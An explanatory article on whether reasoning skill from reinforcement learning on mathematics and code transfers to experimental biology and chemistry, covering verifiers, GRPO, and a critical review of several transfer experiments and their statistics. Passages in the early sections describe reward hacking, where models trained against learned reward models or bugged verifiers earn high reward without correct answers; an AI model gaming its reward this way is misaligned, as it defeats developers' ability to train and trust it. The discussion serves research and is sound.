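# Does reasoning trained on mathematics and code carry over to experimental biology and chemistry?

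## What an automatic verifier is, and why experimental science mostly lacks one

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI released an early one, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes its abilities to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a reward strengthens the successful ones. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) observes that most published work of this type uses practice problems from mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answers immediately. Experimental biology and chemistry offer far fewer such problems. Whether skill gained on mathematics and code carries over to laboratory science is an open research question. The answer affects how much these models can help scientists and how much they could help someone do harm.

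### From raw text to reasoning

Developers build a reasoning model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning models, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked solutions written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the stage that matters most here, the model tries many answers, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that passed. "Base model" means the model before the reasoning training being studied.

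Developers can vary the order of SFT and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero, hypothesizing that human-written reasoning would narrow what the model tried. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek trained the model on a few thousand worked examples before reinforcement learning and added another round of SFT afterward.

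A single step of RLVR is simple enough to do by hand. The training program takes a question with a known answer, has the model write several responses, and gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It must then turn those marks into adjustments. A common formula for this is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which compares each response only with the others to the same question:

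advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model's four answers are 408, 398, 418 and 4,008. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make every token of the first response somewhat more probable and every token of the other three somewhat less probable. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model keep training stable.

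When the model improves to three right answers out of four, each right answer gets only +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model can't learn from comparing them. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets the adjustment to zero in that case. So on any one question, RLVR can strengthen only what the model already sometimes gets right.

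Training R1-Zero took 10,400 steps. Each step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million scored responses. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rewards depended only on the final answer and the format, not the intermediate steps, yet the responses grew longer during training and began to include checks of earlier steps and new attempts by a different method.

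No simple rule can mark an essay or a piece of advice. For open-ended answers, developers use a reward model, a second neural network that scores whole responses and is typically trained on pairs in which one response is marked as preferred. DeepSeek built one for helpfulness from 66,000 such pairs. A reward model only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highly, including responses that exploit the approximation's errors. This is called reward hacking, and it was the main reason DeepSeek's engineers gave for not using neural reward models on R1-Zero's reasoning tasks. In training R1, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because they found that longer use could lead to hacking. GRPO works with both rule-based and learned rewards (*DeepSeekMath* had used it with a reward model), so the difference is how long a model can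 be trained on each before hacking becomes a problem.

### Four properties of a verifier

An automatic verifier is a program that decides quickly, cheaply and reliably whether an answer is correct. If it is used in training, it must also be hard to game. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a similar list of requirements: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, noise is low, and solutions can be ranked by quality. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is an essay's rule of thumb, not a measured relationship, though the history of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) so far fits it.

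A verifier's speed and cost matter because reinforcement learning requires checking a large number of answers. Even within programming, DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because each evaluation took too long, and its R1 model improved little on them over its predecessor.

A verifier may accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and rejecting right answers can make a problem look harder than it is. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes tasks that no model solved in four attempts. In some of them, the verifier had wrongly rejected correct answers. The main cause was that the verifier made the same mistake as the reference solution because it derived its answer in the same way, so every correct response failed.

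A verifier can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail on answers that training has shaped to pass it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the key advantage of RLVR is that it avoids reward-model error, except when answers pass the check without being correct. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested this problem by putting realistic bugs into verifiers for mathematics, code and structured commands to software tools. Models trained against these verifiers earned high rewards by exploiting the bugs, while giving few correct answers.

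### Five cases, from a sum to a failed cell culture

| What the model produces | Speed of the check | Cost | Reliability | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a sum | Instant | Next to nothing | Near-total | High |
| A program, with tests | Seconds, sometimes much longer | Low | Failure is good evidence of error; a pass leaves doubt | Depends on the tests |
| An answer to a textbook chemistry question, with a key | Instant | Low once the key exists | High for a number or a letter, lower for free text | Fairly high, less so if a model does the marking |
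| A predicted yield for an untried reaction | Hours to days | Materials, equipment, staff | Good, within experimental error | High |
| Advice on a failed cell culture | Days to weeks | The same, with repeats | Poor | Low if a model judges the advice |

Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. The check is still useful for training because it takes little computation and is independent of the model.

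Even in programming, one of the two model domains for RLVR, the standard verifier is incomplete. A program that fails a sound test is wrong, but one that passes every public test may still fail on an input nobody thought of. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats this as the general situation wherever full correctness is hard to establish: the available checks test necessary conditions, so a pass means only that they found no fault.

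The chemistry question can be checked because somebody wrote down the answer. If the answer is a single number or a multiple-choice letter, a few lines of code can check it. Free text is harder because a rule that looks for an exact phrase will reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Su and colleagues examined a collection of 638,000 college-level exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including chemistry and basic medicine, and found that only 45.4% of such multi-subject questions had answers simple enough for rules to check. For the rest, they used a language model to compare each response with the expert's reference answer. Independent judgments from two different models agreed almost perfectly on college-level questions (a Cohen's kappa above 0.88, where 1 is complete agreement). Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with a chemist, since both models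 may make the same mistakes, but it suggests that marking against a good answer key is fairly easy.

A reaction's yield is the amount of product a chemist obtains as a percentage of the theoretical maximum. A model's prediction of it is a single number that is easy to compare with a measured yield, but for an untried reaction someone must first run the reaction and measure the product. A laboratory that could run a thousand reactions a day would need more than fourteen years to check as many responses as R1-Zero's training used. Marking a prediction of 62% right or wrong against a measured 58% also requires a tolerance, and repeat runs of the same reaction will differ a little. Developers can avoid the laboratory by using reactions whose yields are already in a database, so that the answer is known in advance, as in an exam. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards of this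 general kind, which score a model's answers against stored scientific labels and allow numerical answers a fixed margin of error.

One great strength of the physical check is that a fluent answer can't change the result of the experiment. But the check still depends on the instruments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, cites the A-Lab, an automated laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned whether it had identified its products correctly.

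Advice on a failed cell culture is the hardest of the five cases to verify. If a researcher's cells have stopped dividing, the model might suggest contamination, a poor batch of growth medium, or too long in culture. To test one suggestion, the researcher has to set up new cultures with and without the change and wait. If the new cells grow, the advice may have been right, or starting afresh may have fixed a different problem. Ding and colleagues note that an assay shows whether a result occurred but doesn't test the model's explanation of why. The original culture is also gone. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025) argues that a model can practise a task only if it can start again, make many attempts and receive a reward for them. A dying culture offers very little opportunity for any of these.

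### A matter of degree

Some mathematics cannot be checked automatically, and some scientific claims can. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the school mathematics questions they examined had a single numerical answer that rules could check. Ding and colleagues rank the available checks in eight levels. Formal proofs, which a computer can verify line by line, are at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, with the unsupported opinion of a language model at the bottom. The levels apply to individual claims, so one piece of work can span several. In a paper on a new catalyst, the arithmetic might sit near the top, the measured yield a little lower, and the proposed mechanism much lower.

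People can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance. Wei's examples are the answer key to a competition problem and the test cases for a programming exercise. Science exams work the same way, so a model can score well in biology without anybody checking its biology in a laboratory. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a widely used set of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1 answered 69.2% of its biology questions correctly on a single attempt, against 61.6% for the earlier GPT-4o, and 64.7% of its chemistry questions, against 40.2%. Marking those answers only required comparing letters. The experiments behind the questions may have taken months, but other people had done them long before, and the question writers knew the results.

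Nobody has an answer key for a new experiment. Ding and colleagues describe the clearest example, a model that predicts the outcome of a clinical trial. The result that would verify the prediction does not exist until doctors run the trial, but the prediction is meant to help them decide how to run it. Until then, a reader can only check that the model's sources are real and its argument is coherent. Developers have imperfect substitutes for this verification, such as simulators and models that judge answers, but each lacks one or more of the four properties.

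The gap between the two kinds of check matters for safety. Developers who fear that a model could help someone misuse biology or chemistry may filter hazardous documents out of its training data. They cannot realistically filter out mathematics and code, which are among the main uses of these models and also help them learn to reason. DeepSeek credits the large share of mathematics and code in its pretraining data with enabling its model to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. A filtered model would therefore lack certain facts but still reason just as well. How much the filter protects then depends on whether that reasoning carries over to laboratory science, and on how many of the missing facts a model could work out without a laboratory.

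## What counts as transfer, and how it is measured

Transfer is the change in a model's performance in one domain caused by training in another. After training on mathematics, a model may do better on chemistry questions (positive transfer), equally well (zero transfer) or worse (negative transfer). In the basic experiment, researchers give a base model a chemistry test, train it only on mathematics, and repeat the test.

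A model's chemistry score can rise after mathematics training even if the model doesn't reason better about chemistry. The model may have become better at presenting its answers, or begun to show knowledge it already had. Both are real effects of the training, but neither enables the model to work out something new about chemistry. The "mathematics" training may also have contained some science, or the model may have seen the test questions during pretraining.

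### Four things that look like transfer

**Better formatting** can raise a model's score without any gain in scientific knowledge. A program that marks a multiple-choice test checks for a letter in an expected place. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may never state a letter, and is then marked wrong regardless of its knowledge. Training on mathematics rewards a clearly stated final answer, which fixes this problem in every subject. Epoch AI's *compute vs accuracy* lists GPQA Diamond scores of 14% for Mistral 7B and 21% for DeepSeek LLM 67B, though guessing among the four options gets 25%. Epoch AI attributes scores below chance to models failing to understand the question format. A model could climb from 14% to 25% without learning any science, so a gain from a starting score below chance may partly reflect better formatting.

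**Science in the training data.** If a training set contains chemistry problems, a better chemistry score reflects in-domain learning rather than transfer. For example, General-Reasoner, which often appears in comparisons of mathematical reasoning, was trained on 232,000 examples that cover chemistry and business as well as mathematics.

**Recovered knowledge.** A model may know a fact but fail to produce it on a given attempt, and training it to write more steps or compare the options before choosing can bring the fact out. This gain is useful, but the scientific knowledge came from pretraining, so a model that never saw the fact would not benefit. One way to look for such hidden knowledge is to give an ordinary model several attempts. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o five attempts at each GPQA Diamond question and counted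 the question as correct if any attempt was right. The result was within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average score. They concluded that a conventional model is very likely to produce a correct line of reasoning in at least one attempt. But the multiple-choice format weakens that conclusion, because five independent guesses among four options include the right one 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), and the best reasoning models in the study averaged 76% to 78%. Questions that require a written answer would separate knowledge from luck much better.

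**Questions seen in pretraining.** Benchmarks are public, and copies end up in the text that developers collect for pretraining. To look for this in mathematics, Balachandran and colleagues compared models' scores on AIME questions from 1983 to 2024 with their scores on the 2025 paper, which was new at the time. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 40% on the old questions and 1% on the new ones. The reasoning models' scores fell by between 7% and 30%. The new paper had only 30 questions, and a harder exam could explain part of the fall, but Llama's drop is hard to explain without some familiarity with the old questions. Prior exposure matters less when researchers compare a base model with a further-trained copy of itself, because both were pretrained on the same text, but the extra training might make memorised answers easier to retrieve.

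### An audit of open models

In July 2025, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tried to measure transfer across many models at once. They describe an audit of more than 20 openly available reasoning models, and their table of results lists 15 distinct ones. They compared each with the model from which its developers had started, using twelve tests in three groups:

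- mathematics: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and OlympiadBench;
- other reasoning: GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench (programming), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (a medical exam);
- non-reasoning tasks, such as answering questions in a conversation or following instructions exactly.

To summarise the results they defined a Transferability Index:

TI = 100 × (mean relative gain on other tasks) ÷ (mean relative gain on mathematics)

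A relative gain is the change in score divided by the starting score, so a rise from 40% to 50% is a relative gain of 25%. An index of 50 means that the relative gain on the other tasks was half the relative gain on mathematics. Huan and colleagues calculated one index for the other reasoning tests and one for the non-reasoning tasks.

Their abstract reports that most models that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains. The indices support this for non-reasoning tasks, where all nine SFT models got worse and five of the six RL models improved. But on the other reasoning tests, 14 of the 15 models have a positive index, including eight of the nine SFT models.

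The audit can't show that the training method made the difference, because the two groups started from different kinds of models. All six RL models began as raw base models, which still had a good deal to learn about formatting. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, which their developers had already taught to converse and follow directions, so they had skills they could lose in further training.

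Results on the two science tests are also more mixed than the indices. HeadQA's questions come from the Spanish exams that rank graduates for specialist training in medicine, nursing, biology, chemistry, psychology and pharmacy (*HEAD-QA v2*, 2025). All nine SFT models improved on GPQA Diamond, but eight of them got worse on HeadQA. The exception was the SFT version of General-Reasoner, whose training data included chemistry. Among the RL models, SimpleRL-7B and SimpleRL-14B lost 8.2 and 10.1 points on GPQA Diamond. Their indices are still +10.0 and +59.9 because gains in programming and planning more than offset these losses.

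### One base model, trained on mathematics alone

For a cleaner comparison, Huan and colleagues trained three copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per problem. They trained the other two by SFT on solutions generated by a larger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, keeping only those that reached the right answer. One SFT copy used solutions from the larger model's "thinking" mode, which reasons at length, and the other used solutions from its "non-thinking" mode.

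| Test (% correct) | Base | RL | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |

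The RL copy improved on all eight tests and also on the four non-reasoning tasks, though by only 0.8 points on the instruction-following task. Both SFT copies got worse on all four of those tasks, and the thinking copy's instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. When Huan and colleagues asked an SFT model for a resignation email, it produced more than 3,000 repetitive tokens about what the request meant.

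They traced the difference to how much training had changed each model. One of their measures was the KL divergence, which compares two models' probabilities for the next token and is zero when those probabilities are identical. On instruction-following prompts, the divergence from the base model was 0.283 for the non-thinking SFT copy and 0.019 for the RL copy. This is a reasonable explanation of why the RL copy forgot less, but it doesn't explain why that copy would gain anything in science. The leading explanation for such gains is that models carry over general strategies. The training method also wasn't the only difference between the runs, since the SFT runs used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) fifty times that of the RL run.

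### Working the index through

I calculated the figures in this part from the scores that Huan and colleagues published. The RL copy's relative gains in mathematics are 328% on AIME 2024, 309% on AIME 2025, 45% on MATH500 and 21% on OlympiadBench, with a mean of 176%. Its relative gains on the other reasoning tests are 35% on GPQA Diamond, 37% on LiveCodeBench, 511% on ACPBench and 7% on HeadQA, with a mean of 148%. The index is therefore 100 × 148 ÷ 176, or about 84.

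| Model | Mean gain, mathematics | Mean gain, other reasoning | Index as published | Index recalculated | Recalculated without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 176% | 148% | +79.6 | +84 | +15 |
| SFT, thinking | 157% | 135% | +68.6 | +86 | −0.5 |
| SFT, non-thinking | 18% | 134% | +741.5 | +741.5 | −25 |

Two of the published figures differ from the recalculated ones. Both exactly match the ratio of gains in percentage points, without dividing by the starting scores. For the RL copy, the point gains add up to 83.3 on other reasoning and 104.7 in mathematics, which gives a ratio of 79.6 as a percentage. The same calculation gives 68.6 for the thinking SFT copy. The third figure, +741.5, follows the formula stated in the paper, so the column seems to mix two measures. With the stated formula throughout, the thinking SFT copy scores slightly higher than the RL copy.

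The larger problem is ACPBench, which supplies 87% of the RL copy's total relative gain on the other reasoning tests. The base model scored only 10.7% on it. Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions, and guessing would beat 10.7% unless each question had at least ten options, so the base model was probably failing to give answers that the marking program could read. The results after training also suggest this. All three copies scored between 65% and 70%, and the highest score came from the non-thinking SFT copy, which had gained least in mathematics and barely improved on AIME. That ranking would be surprising if better mathematical reasoning had produced the gain.

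Without ACPBench, the RL copy's index falls to about 15, and the equivalent ratio in percentage points falls from about 80 to 36. Some positive transfer remains on both measures, and the RL copy still leads both SFT copies, but much of that lead comes from programming. On GPQA Diamond, the RL copy finished only 1.8 points above the thinking SFT copy.

The +741.5 has a simpler cause, the non-thinking SFT copy's small gain in mathematics. This copy gained about as much on other reasoning as the thinking copy did, with almost all of its gain coming from ACPBench. But its mean relative gain in mathematics was only 18%, so the formula divides 134 by 18. An index of this kind is informative only when the gain in mathematics is large, because dividing by a small gain inflates it.

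The index is hard to interpret when the starting model is very weak. Llama3.1-8B scored zero on both AIME exams before training, so the stated formula would require dividing by zero. The RL version has a published index of +88.5, but RL raised the model's GPQA Diamond score only from 2.4% to 5.6%, still far below random guessing.

For laboratory science, the individual scores are more useful than the index. The RL copy gained 15.1 points on GPQA Diamond and 2.6 on HeadQA. The HeadQA result may be a poor measure of medical reasoning, because all the scores on that exam are suspiciously low. According to *Medmarks* (2026), questions in the exam's updated version have four or five options, so guessing would score 20% to 25%. In the audit, the fully trained Qwen3-14B scored 65.0% on GPQA Diamond in thinking mode but only 35.2% on HeadQA. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026)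 reports 83.7% for GPT-4o-mini on the English version of HeadQA and 74.4% for Phi-4-mini-Reasoning, a small model. Because these are different models, the comparison suggests but does not prove that the way Huan and colleagues ran the exam lowered the scores. Most of this experiment's evidence for transfer to science therefore comes from GPQA Diamond, and not all later experiments found the same result.

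### What GPQA Diamond can show

GPQA Diamond contains the 198 hardest questions from a set of 448 that specialists wrote. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the selection rule kept a question only if both expert checkers answered it correctly and most of the non-experts got it wrong. The non-experts were skilled people from other fields who had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The test therefore measures something that a quick search does not supply.

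With only 198 questions, chance noticeably affects every score. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score, the typical size of chance variation, is approximately √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For the base model's 42.6%, that is √(0.426 × 0.574 ÷ 198), or about 3.5 percentage points. The RL copy's 57.7% has the same standard error. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gain of 15.1 points is about three standard errors and is unlikely to be luck. The RL copy's 1.8-point advantage over the thinking SFT copy is well under one standard error, and the non-thinking copy's 6.1-point gain is only slightly more than one, so chance could explain either. These standard errors are slightly too large, because all the copies answered the same questions and Huan and colleagues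 averaged three attempts at each.

Performance in a single subject is much harder to measure. Balachandran and colleagues count 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and only 19 in biology. Biology is less than a tenth of the test, and each biology question is worth more than 5 points of the biology score. At a score of 50%, the standard error is about 11.5 points in biology and a little over 5 in chemistry. In OpenAI's figures, o1's lead over GPT-4o amounts to about one and a half questions in biology and about 23 in chemistry.

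The subject split matters even more for transfer from mathematics. Balachandran and colleagues found that all the reasoning models they tested did more than 25% better in physics than in chemistry or biology, even though the models wrote less in physics. They suggest this is because many of the physics problems consist of several simple mathematical steps, while the chemistry and biology problems depend more on knowledge and field-specific procedures, such as breaking down a reaction. Training on mathematics could therefore raise a model's GPQA Diamond score simply because the test contains a lot of applied mathematics.

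The RL copy's entire gain could have come from physics, with no extra correct answers in chemistry or biology. The gain of 15.1 points is about 30 questions, and the base model got about 49 physics questions wrong if it did equally well in every subject. Huan and colleagues published only a combined score, so their tables don't show how the 30 questions divide among the subjects. Measuring this would take little extra work, because Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a standard testing tool, can run the questions for one subject at a time.

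GPQA Diamond has also become too easy for the strongest models. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, last updated on 1 September 2026, is 95.45% (189 of 198 questions), and the company no longer runs the test on new releases. The test is still usable for controlled experiments of this kind, provided that researchers report chemistry and biology separately from physics, because a 14-billion-parameter base model that starts at 43% has plenty of room to improve.

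## Experiments on transfer from mathematics and code, and why they disagree

In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on GPQA Diamond by 15.1 points. Other groups ran similar experiments with different starting models, training problems and tests. Some found gains in science, some found no change, and one found losses on questions about medicine, law and finance. Some of the disagreement seems real, but much of it comes from small tests and from answers that the marking programs could not parse.

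### Gains in the trained domain, losses outside it

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first studied models that other developers had already trained. From Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, they chose 18 that had been through reinforcement learning on published data. They compared each one with its base model on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in programming and five that they call knowledge-intensive. Two of those five are medical, namely PubMedQA, which has questions about the findings of biomedical papers, and MedQA, which has medical exam questions. The other three cover law, finance and checking statements against tables.

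On average, the models gained 2.87 points on benchmarks from their own training domains and lost 3.19 points on the rest. Three models lost more than 20 points outside their training domains and one gained 24. Without those four, the average loss outside the training domains is 0.3 points. Eight of the 18 models also got worse in their own training domains, so their training had problems beyond poor transfer. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, and lost 0.27 on the knowledge-intensive tasks.

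To separate real changes from chance, Hu and colleagues used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. If a base model gets 40 questions out of 100 right and the trained model gets 50, the odds rise from 40/60, or 0.67, to 50/50, or 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 means the trained model did worse. The test compares the two models within each benchmark before pooling the results, so a score on a hard benchmark is never compared with one on an easy benchmark. It then calculates how often chance alone would produce a pooled ratio so far from 1. With thousands of answers pooled, even small changes are statistically significant. One model's ratio of 0.95 was significant, although its out-of-domain score fell by only 1.3 points. The test also doesn't distinguish worse reasoning from a change in how the model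 presented its answers.

The 18 models differ in their data, algorithms and settings, any of which could have affected transfer. For a cleaner comparison, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each on 40,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive subjects. The base model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 across everything else. Its programming score rose, so the loss came from the knowledge-intensive tasks. The code copy also got significantly worse on those tasks.

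The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions produced the most puzzling result. Its average reward rose by 71% during training, but it also got significantly worse on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks, while improving in mathematics. If practice on non-mathematical questions did not help with medicine and law, the mathematics copy's failure there is weak evidence about mathematics in particular. A model this small may have had little left to gain on those benchmarks from this kind of training.

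Some of the medical scores may also be unreliable. One base model in the survey, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 3.26% on PubMedQA. The answer to each PubMedQA question is yes, no or maybe, so random guessing would score about 33%. The marking program probably failed to find most of this model's answers.

### Which subjects gain from practice in another

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found more encouraging results for science. They assembled practice problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, and on a mixture of all 18,000.

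The models improved at mathematics, code and science when they practised in other domains, but they hardly improved at logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on problems from those domains. The pattern was similar for both model sizes, although the larger model also gained a little on tables. Practice in other domains raised scores on easier mathematics and programming tests much more than on two harder ones, AIME (mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Training on the mixture of domains worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better.

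The result for science comes from 200 questions in SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice exam covering many graduate subjects. At a score of 30%, the standard error is a little over 3 points. Cheng and colleagues also tested each model every ten training steps and kept the version with the highest average on the same tests they used for the comparison, which favours versions that scored well by chance. Their main chart rescales each column from its lowest score to its highest, so a difference of a few points can look as large as one of thirty.

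In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and four domains with 5,000 training problems each. They trained with GRPO for 15 epochs (passes through the problems) and recorded scores at the first and last steps.

| Trained on | MATH500, first → last | GPQA, first → last |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 |
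| Logic | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 |

Every kind of training raised the mathematics score by at least 18 points. Every copy of the model also improved on GPQA, but training on mathematics, which should share the most with physics and chemistry, helped least. Training on puzzles raised the GPQA score by twice as much as training on mathematics did. All four copies started far below the 25% expected from guessing, and the ones trained on mathematics and logic were still below 25% after training.

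Yang and colleagues then trained models on two domains in sequence, and the order made a large difference. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on GPQA. Training on mathematics first and science second gave 40.8%, while the reverse order gave 25.4%. Training on science before mathematics also gave a lower MATH500 score than training on mathematics alone, 77.8% against 82.8%. They concluded that science and mathematics are the domains most easily disturbed by other training and that logic and puzzles are comparatively robust, though training on science before logic still cut the logic score by 7.6 points.

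The order effect also appears in their three-domain runs, which combined mathematics and science with either logic or puzzles. Final GPQA scores ranged from 36% to 39% in the six sequences where science came after mathematics, and from 26% to 32% in the six where it came before. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mixing all the problems together avoided the loss and gave the best science scores, 40.0% and 41.6%.

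### A verifier or a reward model

In most experiments on transfer, the type of problem and the type of reward change together. Yin, Fu and colleagues varied them separately in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts from one of three sources at a time: competition mathematics, exam-style questions collected from the web (mostly in science and engineering) and ordinary chat requests. They rewarded the answers with either a verifier or a reward model that scored them without a reference answer.

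| Training | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 43.4 | 82.9 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 38.9 | 84.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 49.0 | 81.1 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 45.5 | 78.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 82.3 |

RLVR on mathematics raised the MATH500 score by 8.2 points and left the GPQA Diamond score unchanged. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised MATH500 almost as much and raised GPQA Diamond to 49.0%. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, so the model probably didn't learn much new mathematics from them. It more likely became better at using what it already knew. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised MATH500 to 76.4%, which was more than half of the eventual gain and supports this interpretation.

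Yin and colleagues also found that better formatting explained little of the mathematics gains. Only 1.8% of the base model's MATH500 answers had sound reasoning in an unreadable format, while 26.6% had faulty reasoning. Training on mathematics with a verifier cut the faulty share to 19.6%. The analysis covered only mathematics, so it does not show what caused any gain on GPQA Diamond.

### How much is chance?

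The gap between 43.4% and 49.0% is 11 questions out of 198, only slightly more than one standard error. Yin and colleagues published enough repeat results to show how easily it could disappear. When they trained on chat prompts with two smaller reward models, GPQA Diamond came out at 41.9% and 42.9%, a little below the base model. When they trained one mixture of mathematics and chat twice, changing only the random seed, they got 45.0% and 49.0%. The scores also moved up and down during training:

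| Epoch | Mathematics, verifier | Web questions, verifier | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 38.4 |
| 5 | 47.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| 10 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 43.9 |
| 15 | 43.4 | 38.9 | 49.0 |

If the experiment had stopped after five epochs, the web questions would have looked best for science, with mathematics and chat tied. The published comparison uses epoch 15, where the web questions look worst. The reward model may still have a small advantage, because it also scored higher when the experiment was repeated with Qwen3-8B-Base (47.0% and 47.5%, against 43.4% and 44.9% with verifiers). But the unchanged 43.4% should not count as evidence that mathematics training does nothing for science, because on a test this small a true gain of five points could easily look like no gain.

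Chance is much less likely to explain the larger effects. Yang and colleagues found a drop of about three standard errors when mathematics training followed science training, and Huan and colleagues measured a gain of about three standard errors.

### The same model at 11% and at 43%

Yang et al. and Yin et al. both started from Qwen3-4B-Base, but before training it scored about 10% on GPQA in Yang et al.'s experiment and 43.4% in Yin et al.'s. The model's knowledge of science was the same in both, but the experiments differed in how the researchers asked the questions, how the model gave its answers and how a program read them.

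In the four-domain experiment, the model's science score rose from 10.7% to 19.6% after mathematics training and was highest, at 41.6%, after mixed training. The untrained model scored higher than that under the other experiment's conditions. Most of the improvement was therefore probably the model learning to give an answer that the program could mark, rather than transfer. That would also explain why training on puzzles seemed to raise science scores more than training on mathematics did.

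The order effect may have a similar cause. The science problems were all multiple-choice, like GPQA, while mathematics problems end in a number or an expression. A model that practises mathematics last may stop giving clear letters, which would lower its GPQA score even if it were no worse at science. But practising logic problems after science lowered the score by only 0.8 points, although those problems, in which a solver works out who is lying, have no lettered answers either. This counts against answer format as a full explanation, and real interference between mathematics and science remains possible. Counting the answers that the program could not read would help to separate a formatting problem from real interference.

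Other experiments show how large these effects can be. Yin and colleagues' model fell from 58.5% to 7.3% on HumanEval after one epoch of mathematics training with a verifier, then reached 81.1% after five epochs. They attribute the early scores mostly to the model learning the response format. When they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics instead, the model scored only 10.1% on GPQA Diamond, though it still scored 65.8% on MATH500. Huan and colleagues got 55.9% on GPQA Diamond from a larger model after SFT on long mathematical solutions. The 10.1% score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that answers were cut off or misread.

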